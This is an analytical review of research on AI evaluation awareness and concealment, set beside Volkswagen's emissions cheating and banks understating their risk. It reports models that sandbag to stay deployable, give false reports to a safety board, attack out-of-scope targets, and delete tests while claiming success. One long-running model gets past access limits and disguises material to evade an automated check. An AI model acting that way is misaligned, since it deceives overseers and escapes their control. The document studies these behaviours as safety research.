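Agents are harder to simulate than conversations because the results of their commands depend on files and outside services. Williams and colleagues had a second language model make up those results, then showed a third model one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The third model chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time at first. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, once the simulating model had the original records, the code files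 and other aids.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, warns that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. It adds that simulated deployment has the same weakness, because inconsistent results from simulated tools can reveal that the deployment isn't real.

### The same target called real and simulated

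In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through simulated hacking exercises modelled on recent incidents, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. Within a single run, the model often called the same target real at one point and simulated at another. It sometimes attacked a target it had earlier called probably real.

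Some of its reasons for suspecting a simulation were good, such as a bug in a simulated puzzle. Others were wrong, as when it claimed that a string was fake because it was one character short, although the string had the correct 64 characters. It also often wrote that it should treat everything as real in case it was, but did not always hold back.

Järviniemi and colleagues compared eight models on 100 exercises of this kind. They counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and how often it stated that the results of its commands were fabricated.

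| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

The two models that attacked most often have very different values in the last column, so recognizing the simulation can't fully explain the attacks. It may still account for some of GPT-6 Astra's. Souly and colleagues add that a model may call its targets simulated to justify an attack, in which case the statement isn't the cause.

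Mythos 5's behaviour gives some support for this. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer in the July incident was real, they found 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the answers, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, although people who use such assistants keep these files too. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive is finishing the assigned task.

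### Adding and removing the recognition

Evaluation awareness can make safety results misleading only if it changes behaviour. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research could not rule out that the low deception rates of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 were partly due to the model's awareness of being tested.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a more direct test on the same model. The researchers used a method that links patterns of activity inside the network to words the model is inclined to use later. They applied it to a well-known scenario in which the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. The patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before the model had written anything. The model never resorted to blackmail without intervention, but it threatened blackmail in some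 runs when the researchers switched off these patterns and others associated with evaluation awareness.

Lena Park, writing for the news site Forkast, reports that the model wrote about being tested in 71 per cent of runs without the suppression and 3 per cent with it. Without the suppression, the model did not resort to blackmail in any of 180 runs. That result is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.7 per cent, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often the model resorted to blackmail with the suppression. Anthropic writes only "some runs" in its summary. The suppression may also have affected more than the model's recognition of the test, because a model can use the idea of a "scenario" for other purposes. Blackmail is an open threat, so the experiment shows that recognition can restrain a model but not that the model hides anything.

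Other models have shown a similar pattern. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed evaluation awareness and decreased when they added it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in a coding environment that tempts models to cheat. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when its instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the same line, the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. The author describes the work as very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment.

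*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the safety report for Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, Anthropic's reviewers found internal signs that the model was aware of being tested, connected to a concrete choice it made, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. The safety report gives little indication of whether this awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

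### Worse in tests than in use

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in a safety test and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the test, which is the opposite of the usual worry that a model behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere.

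The news site Infobae reports that the test measured whether a model respects warnings, and that the real cases came from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The models' success rates were 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the test than in the real cases. The share of runs in which a model wrote that it was being tested ranged across models from 57 to 84 per cent in the test and from 5 to 24 per cent in the real cases.

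The models' success depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 46.1 per cent of test runs overall, compared with 61.3 per cent of runs where they correctly guessed that they should respect warnings and 22.8 per cent where they guessed that the test was about resisting planted malicious instructions. A model that made this mistake probably took the warning for one of the planted instructions and ignored it.

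Hsu and Arnesen tested this by varying what they told the models. Telling the models only that they were in a test made no significant difference, but telling them the test's correct purpose raised their success substantially, and telling them a wrong purpose lowered it. This may also explain why one added line affected Fable 5.2 so much, since that line included what the benchmark measured as well as the fact that it was a benchmark.

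*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar split for a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, on safety prompts. When the model wrote that someone was testing its ability to follow instructions, it was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply than when it wrote that someone was testing its boundaries.

Of these results, Hsu and Arnesen's come closest to testing whether a planner knows what its simulator covers. They suggest that knowing what the judge looks for changes a model's behaviour more than knowing that a judge exists. The first kind of knowledge made the models safer by the test's own standard, but the experiment gave them nothing to gain from harms that standard didn't cover. The test cases were only approximately matched to real ones, and six models is a small sample. OpenAI adds that models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still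 useful for comparing models.

### Reasons to want approval

A model that breaks a rule may just be trying to finish its task. To test for a motive, researchers change what the model stands to gain and see whether its behaviour also changes.

A 2025 anti-scheming study by OpenAI and Apollo Research measured covert actions, such as falsifying a log or deliberately doing badly in a test. After the researchers trained OpenAI's o3 to reason from written rules against deception, its rate of covert action fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent. But o3 sometimes wrote that a scenario looked like an alignment test, and recognising a test made it less likely to act covertly. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from o3 recognising the tests.

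*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) traced where o3's reasoning about tests came from. During training that was meant only to improve its abilities and included no alignment tests, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. It also reasoned more about grading and oversight in tests of ability.

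Schoen and Nitishinskaya varied the incentive in one comparison. The model took a question-and-answer test and learned that a score above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In a control version, a score below the same threshold would block it. The model's reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly over training only in the version where doing badly would keep it deployable. Between the end of that training and the model's release, the rate of deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent of runs. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think the consequences for deployment at least partly motivated this behaviour, which persisted under many variations of the test.

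Another of their tests resembles a planner facing a judge. The model fills in a private survey that will decide which abilities it receives in a later deployment. It then has to give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse the upgrades if the answers make the model seem too eager for power. The model knows what the board objects to and can change the copy. Its rate of misconduct was high throughout training and showed no significant net change, while it wrote more and more about oversight and reward. The test shows the model giving false reports to a judge, but the model's chain of thought did not make its motive clear.

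The hacking exercises suggest that most of the attacks came from reading the task too broadly rather than from a settled wish to do harm. When Souly and colleagues told GPT-6 Astra explicitly that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, its most serious attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Misreading the task is a less plausible excuse for those four, because the model had been told the limits explicitly.

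### Reasons left unsaid

GPT-6 Astra was often open with the people who had set its task. In the ten exercises that had provoked the most misconduct in early testing, it asked permission for a specific action in 82 per cent of runs, which a planner that wanted to hide its purpose would have little reason to do. The only reply was an automated message to use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as permission. It was less open with outsiders, and often gave misleading explanations to the maintainers of the projects it attacked.

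Researchers looking for hidden reasons usually start with the chain of thought, which works only if the model writes its reasons down. In another of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, the model records a value above a permitted limit and is under pressure to falsify the log. Between the end of capability training and release, the rate of misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, and the rate of reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. The model may have learned to be honest for good reasons or learned not to write about oversight, and the researchers were still working on a way to tell which.

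Models may respond to being tested without writing anything about it. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the openly available models it surveyed almost never wrote about being tested, and measured their internal activity instead. According to Kumari in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

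Researchers have detected some dishonesty by measuring patterns of activity inside models. Anthropic examined a run in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The pattern for "manipulation" was active as it wrote the false numbers. In another model, which researchers had trained to write sabotaged code, the patterns for "secretly" and "fraud" were active at the start of its answers to ordinary coding requests. However, Anthropic found that well-practised skills, such as writing fluent Spanish, bypass these patterns, so the method might miss concealment that training had made routine.

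Dishonest reports also occur in real work. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success and severe evasion of monitoring, each in about 2 per cent of sessions. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, mentioned this in its private reasoning and then told the user that it had converted the tests. The agent plainly concealed the deletion, but the harm was small and the concealment seems to have served only to make the work look finished.

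OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. It also showed more signs of evaluation awareness and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought.

### The comparison with ape-language research

*Lessons from a Chimp*, a 2025 paper by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compared research on scheming with the attempts in the 1970s to teach sign language to apes. The ape researchers reported striking single episodes, read human meanings into them and often lacked the controls that would have ruled out simpler explanations. Summerfield and colleagues argued that work on scheming repeated these mistakes by relying on anecdotes and contrived prompts, describing models in terms of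 human desires and lacking a clear theory of what would count as scheming. If a prompt tells a model to pursue a goal no matter what, the model's misconduct may only show that it follows instructions.

Later work answers part of this criticism. The survey and the question-and-answer test do not push the model towards a goal, although the log test does. The question-and-answer test also has a control in which only the incentive changes. Järviniemi and colleagues varied the evidence available to the model one step at a time, and Hsu and Arnesen varied the stated purpose of a test. Not every case is an artificial story, since the July incident involved a real maintainer and Zhang's sessions came from real users.

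Other parts of the criticism still apply. The ten exercises behind several of the GPT-6 Astra figures were chosen because they provoked misconduct, so those figures are not estimates of how common it is. The researchers acknowledge that they hand-picked the published excerpts from chains of thought, and language models did much of the grading. The term "motivated reasoning" also describes the model in human terms. Järviniemi and colleagues support it with a measurable pattern in which all the invalid arguments pointed in the same direction, but they call their evidence about its cause relatively indirect. Without access to the training process, they can't confirm that training rewarded finishing the task at the expense of weighing the evidence.

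### All four conditions at once

None of these experiments combines all four conditions with a simulator that checks plans. The models that foresaw harm did not have to pass a preview. The survey test had a judge whose concerns the model knew, but no physical harm to foresee. The studies of evaluation awareness measured whether models could recognise a test, but did not give them a known blind spot and something to gain from using it.

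Researchers could turn the building example into such an experiment by using a language model as the planner. They could repeat the test that changes only whether the planner expects the judge to see damp, and also vary whether the planner gains anything from approval. To test foresight, they would ask separate copies of the model directly what each schedule does to the walls. The planner would also have to explain its choice to the judge, so that the researchers could compare the explanation with the planner's chain of thought and internal activity.

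A concealing planner would submit damp schedules more often when they were both hidden and rewarded, and would give the judge other reasons for them. About 140 runs in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the rate of damp schedules from 5 to 15 per cent. The researchers would have to start from real building records and measure evaluation awareness in every group, because telling a planner about a missing moisture variable may make the task look like a test.

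## Field records of designs made to pass a known test

Engineers and managers at Volkswagen met all four conditions for deliberate concealment. They knew their diesel cars would exceed the pollution limits on the road, knew how the official test worked, wanted the cars approved and misled the regulators about the results. Large banks had a similar opportunity when regulators let them use their own risk models to set their capital requirements, although their intent is harder to show. Neither case involves AI, but both have years of measurements of what happened after approval, which the experiments lack.

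### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A laboratory emissions test measures a car's exhaust as a proxy for what it will emit on the road. During the short test, the car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. In the United States, a manufacturer can't sell a model until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies it, based partly on these tests. California's Air Resources Board issues a separate approval.

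Between 2009 and 2015 Volkswagen sold about 585,000 diesel cars in the United States, including Audis and Porsches, with software that made them behave differently during emissions tests. The cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of air pollutants, in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times that limit in normal driving, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

A small independent study revealed this. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, asked engineers at West Virginia University to test European diesel cars sold in America. The university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), recalled that it had proposed a budget of about $194,000, received about $69,000 and owed much to "serendipity". According to the ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, the team drove three cars over set routes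 in California with portable measuring equipment. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on motorways, and tested two in the California regulator's laboratory.

The team published its results in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014). WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen exceeded the American standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. The study detected the excess emissions because it measured the pollutant itself, in conditions that the cars' designers had not prepared for.

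### How investigators established intent

The measurements showed a gap but not its cause. Volkswagen staff learned of the results in March 2014. For the next 17 months they gave regulators false explanations, such as driving patterns and technical problems, and offered repairs without mentioning the software. California's regulator became suspicious, ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions, but it still could not rely on the answers. In March 2015 Audi employees told the regulator that their larger diesel engines did not have the same problem. The regulator approved those cars the next day, although they too had software that cheated the test.

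The regulators then threatened to withhold approval of the 2016 models. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed supervisors and told California's regulator that some of the cars treated their emissions differently in the laboratory and on the road. Volkswagen admitted the cheating two weeks later.

The best evidence of intent is the statement of facts in the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, which Volkswagen accepted as true in 2017. In 2006 supervisors realised that they could not design a diesel car that met the coming emissions limits and sold well in America. Some engineers objected to cheating the test, but at a meeting that November a supervisor decided to go ahead and told those present, in effect, not to get caught.

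When parts began to fail in customers' cars in 2012, engineers suspected the software and used a document to explain it to two other supervisors, who each told them to destroy the document. The company later made the software better at recognising a test, and installed the new version in customers' cars during maintenance. Employees began deleting documents shortly before the admission in 2015, and about 40 people deleted thousands of files. The company later recovered many of the files and interviewed hundreds of witnesses for the investigation.

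The company and the prosecutors agreed on these facts, so no trial tested them. They are still much stronger evidence of intent than the studies of language models provide, because they show people discussing the test and the need for secrecy years before anyone caught them. The cars also behaved differently when someone was testing them, which is the pattern that the counterfactual test is meant to detect in a planner. But that pattern could not show who had known about the software or why they had approved it.

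### Lawful tuning to the test

A manufacturer can also widen the gap between laboratory and road without any software that recognises a test. Suppose the limit is 100 units of pollution per kilometre, averaged over a test with nine-tenths of its distance at town speeds and one-tenth at motorway speeds. Engineers fit exhaust-cleaning equipment that is just large enough for town driving. The car emits 60 units in town and 300 on the motorway, so its test result is

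$$0.9 \times 60 + 0.1 \times 300 = 84,$$

and it passes. A driver who does half of each emits 180 units per kilometre, almost twice the limit.

An investigator could tell this tuned car from Volkswagen's by driving the test sequence on a real road. The tuned car would still emit about 84 units, because it responds to speed the same way everywhere. Volkswagen's car, which recognises the test, would emit more outside the laboratory.

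American law let a car reduce its emission controls in some conditions, for example to protect the engine from damage, but the manufacturer had to declare and justify every feature that did this. A design with no such feature can be legal and still deliberately conceal harm. Suppose an engineer picks the cheapest equipment that passes the test. An engineer who looks only at the test result is exploiting an error in the test, but one who picks the equipment because the test hardly covers motorways is concealing harm. Adding more motorway driving to the test would help in both cases, whereas a car that recognises tests could pass any laboratory sequence it recognised.

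European officials were working on adding on-road tests to the approval process before the scandal. ICCT (2014) combined on-road measurements of 15 diesel cars, covering 97 trips and more than 140 hours of driving. Most of the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to a European Commission working group that was preparing the change. The on-road test became binding for new models in September 2017, and at first allowed up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides.

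After that, a manufacturer could no longer get approval by controlling emissions only during a fixed laboratory sequence, because traffic, hills and weather differ from trip to trip. But the rules still define which trips count, including the permitted ranges of temperature and altitude. A designer who knows those ranges can neglect emissions outside them.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

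Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, to absorb losses. Banks would rather hold less capital. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007, a large bank could use its own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year. A lower estimate meant the loan required less capital. Supervisors had to approve each model, but many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters. A bank had more power than the planner in a simulated preview because it chose the loans and also built the models that assessed them.

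Banks moved to the new rules one group of loans at a time, as supervisors approved the models. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses this staggered rollout to compare estimates of the same risk with and without a reason to understate it. Suppose two banks lend to the same firm in the same year, but the second is still waiting for its model to be approved. Both estimate the firm's probability of default, but only the first bank's estimate affects its capital requirement. On average, the two estimates should agree.

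In the German records, banks' estimates of a firm's risk were 22 to 29 per cent lower when the estimates affected their capital requirements than when they didn't. If a bank whose estimate didn't affect its capital put a firm's risk at 0.38 per cent, a bank whose estimate did would typically put the same firm's risk at about 0.27 to 0.30 per cent, and its capital requirement would be 12.5 to 17.5 per cent lower as a result. For all the loans under the new rules, using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised the required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

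The banks could not have produced this result by choosing which loans to move, because they had to transfer whole groups of loans and could not move them back (Behn, Haselmann and Vig 2015, an earlier draft). A lack of skill does not easily explain it either, because the same banks' estimates showed no such bias where the estimates did not affect capital. The understatement was also largest where it saved the most, such as at banks short of capital.

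The interest rates suggest that the banks knew they were understating risk. On average they charged more for the loans whose risk they understated, so they priced in risk that they left out of their reports to the regulator. A learned simulator can similarly use a fact in its calculations and leave it out of its prediction. But interest rates are an imperfect sign of what a bank believes, since weak competition can also raise them.

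The estimated risk of existing loans did not change significantly when they moved to the new rules. This is evidence against outright falsification, because a bank that was simply altering its figures would have lowered the estimates then. For new loans, however, the problem was worse. By 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform fell short of actual default rates by about one percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before.

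Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, since the models seem to have become less accurate once capital depended on them. A bank could get this result through blind search, by favouring borrowers with low estimated risk without anyone knowing which estimates were wrong. The study gives good evidence that incentives shaped the errors, but it can't show how many were deliberate.

### Losses that exceeded the banks' forecasts

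Trading gives a faster check than lending because each day's loss is known by the end of the day. Banks report a figure called value at risk, which their trading loss should exceed on only one day in 100. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so an accurate value-at-risk model should average 0.63 of these breaches a quarter, however risky the bank's investments are.

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected 497 quarterly records from 16 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, covering 2002 to 2013. The average was 0.54 breaches a quarter, close to what accurate models would produce. But it was 0.09 before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009. To separate strategy from honest error, they divide the shortfall in a bank's reported risk into parts:

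$$\text{actual} - \text{reported} = \big[G(\sigma_{\text{realised}}) - G(\sigma_{\text{predicted}})\big] + \varphi(\text{incentives}) + \text{noise}$$

Here $\sigma$ is how much prices vary, and $G$ converts that variation into a value at risk. The bracket is the unintentional error from a model that overestimates or underestimates this variation. The next term, $\varphi$, is the part that depends on what the bank gains from a low figure.

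Nobody outside the bank can observe the bracket directly, so Begley and colleagues tested whether breaches became more frequent when a bank had more incentive to understate its risk. They compared each bank with its own average, to remove lasting differences in skill, and with other banks in the same quarter, to remove shocks that hit the whole market. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more breaches that quarter. They estimate that such a bank was understating its risk by about 20 per cent. This is consistent with a simple calculation in which losses follow a normal distribution. They would then exceed a figure that is 20 per cent too low on about two days a quarter instead of 0.63.

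Regulators count breaches over a year. A bank with five or more faces closer scrutiny, and its capital requirement for trading can rise by up to a third. If daily losses are independent and normally distributed, an honest bank with a perfect model would reach five breaches in about 11 per cent of years, while a bank that understated its risk by a fifth would stay below five in about the same share. The check catches most underreporting of that size, but only after a delay that may greatly benefit a bank short of capital.

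The penalty also allowed a second test of whether banks were acting strategically. A bank with four to eight breaches in the past three quarters already expects extra scrutiny, so it has less to lose from another breach than a bank with three or fewer. Banks with four to eight breaches averaged 2.38 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with three or fewer.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because only 24 records fall into the first group, and a bank that honestly used a poor model would also tend to have breaches in consecutive quarters. Begley and colleagues argue that the quality of models is unlikely to change sharply at the threshold, which is plausible but impossible to check without seeing the models. They also found that when a bank had less capital, its reported risk responded less to recent swings in the market. This suggests that banks may have used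 their freedom to choose the volatility figures.

*Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018) found a similar pattern among banks that lend jointly to the same borrower, where those with less capital reported lower risk. Strategic reporting is therefore a better explanation than honest error for the banks as a group. But none of the three studies can show that a particular report was deliberately false, because none had internal records like those from Volkswagen.

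### A long-running model at OpenAI

Failures can also appear after deployment because the tests were too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it behaved in unwanted ways that the tests before deployment had not shown. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

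In one case, the model had instructions to post a result only to an internal channel. It instead followed the rules of a public benchmark, which called for publication, and took about an hour to find a way past the limits on outside access. People watching the model in real use noticed such failures and suspended it.

OpenAI explains that tests built for shorter tasks can miss what a persistent model does over hours or days, just as a two-day preview would miss mould that takes two months to grow on walls. The company gives no indication that the model had behaved well in the tests because it recognised them.

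A second incident comes closer to concealment. An automated check blocked the model while it was trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. The model then deliberately disguised the material that had triggered the check, so that the check would not recognise it. But it did not hide its purpose from people, since it told the user what it was doing and wrote the same thing in its private reasoning.

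The incident shows that a model can learn what an automated check misses and use that knowledge without being told to. It is weaker evidence on whether models also hide this from people, because OpenAI chose which examples to publish and a model that had also misled its user would have been harder to notice.

Before restoring limited access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows each task throughout and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. There were few replays, and the model did not always misbehave again in them. OpenAI reported no serious evasion in the several weeks since access resumed, but that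 is a short record for a model whose failures had appeared only in long use.

### Where the comparison with an AI planner breaks down

Volkswagen sold the same few engines for years, so tests of three cars could raise doubts about hundreds of thousands. An AI planner, however, may write a new schedule for every building and hide a different harm in each. The comparison with cars holds better when an owner reuses one approved plan in many places, because the owner can measure its effects in a few before extending it to the rest.

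Volkswagen needed many people to carry out its plan, and some of them objected, but about nine years passed between the first objections and the disclosure to California's regulator, which came only when the company needed approval for its next models. A single AI planner may have no colleagues who could object or inform the authorities, but researchers can question many copies of it, read its chain of thought and restart it from the same point with one fact changed. Investigators could not rerun Volkswagen's November 2006 meeting to see what the supervisor would have decided if the official test had taken place on the road.

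People can also face punishment. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in American criminal and civil penalties, and prosecutors indicted six executives and employees, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The court also put the company on probation for three years under an independent monitor, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. v. Volkswagen*. The prospect of fines did not stop the concealment, which continued for more than a year after employees briefed a supervisor in April 2014 on what discovery could cost. An AI planner can't pay a fine or go to prison, but the company that runs it can be punished, so that company has a reason to measure what approved plans actually do.

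Measuring after approval helped in these cases because the harm was continuing and someone could still limit it. Regulators could stop the sale of new cars, supervisors could raise a bank's capital requirement, and OpenAI could suspend its model. Such measurements, like runtime monitors, come too late when the harm can't be undone.
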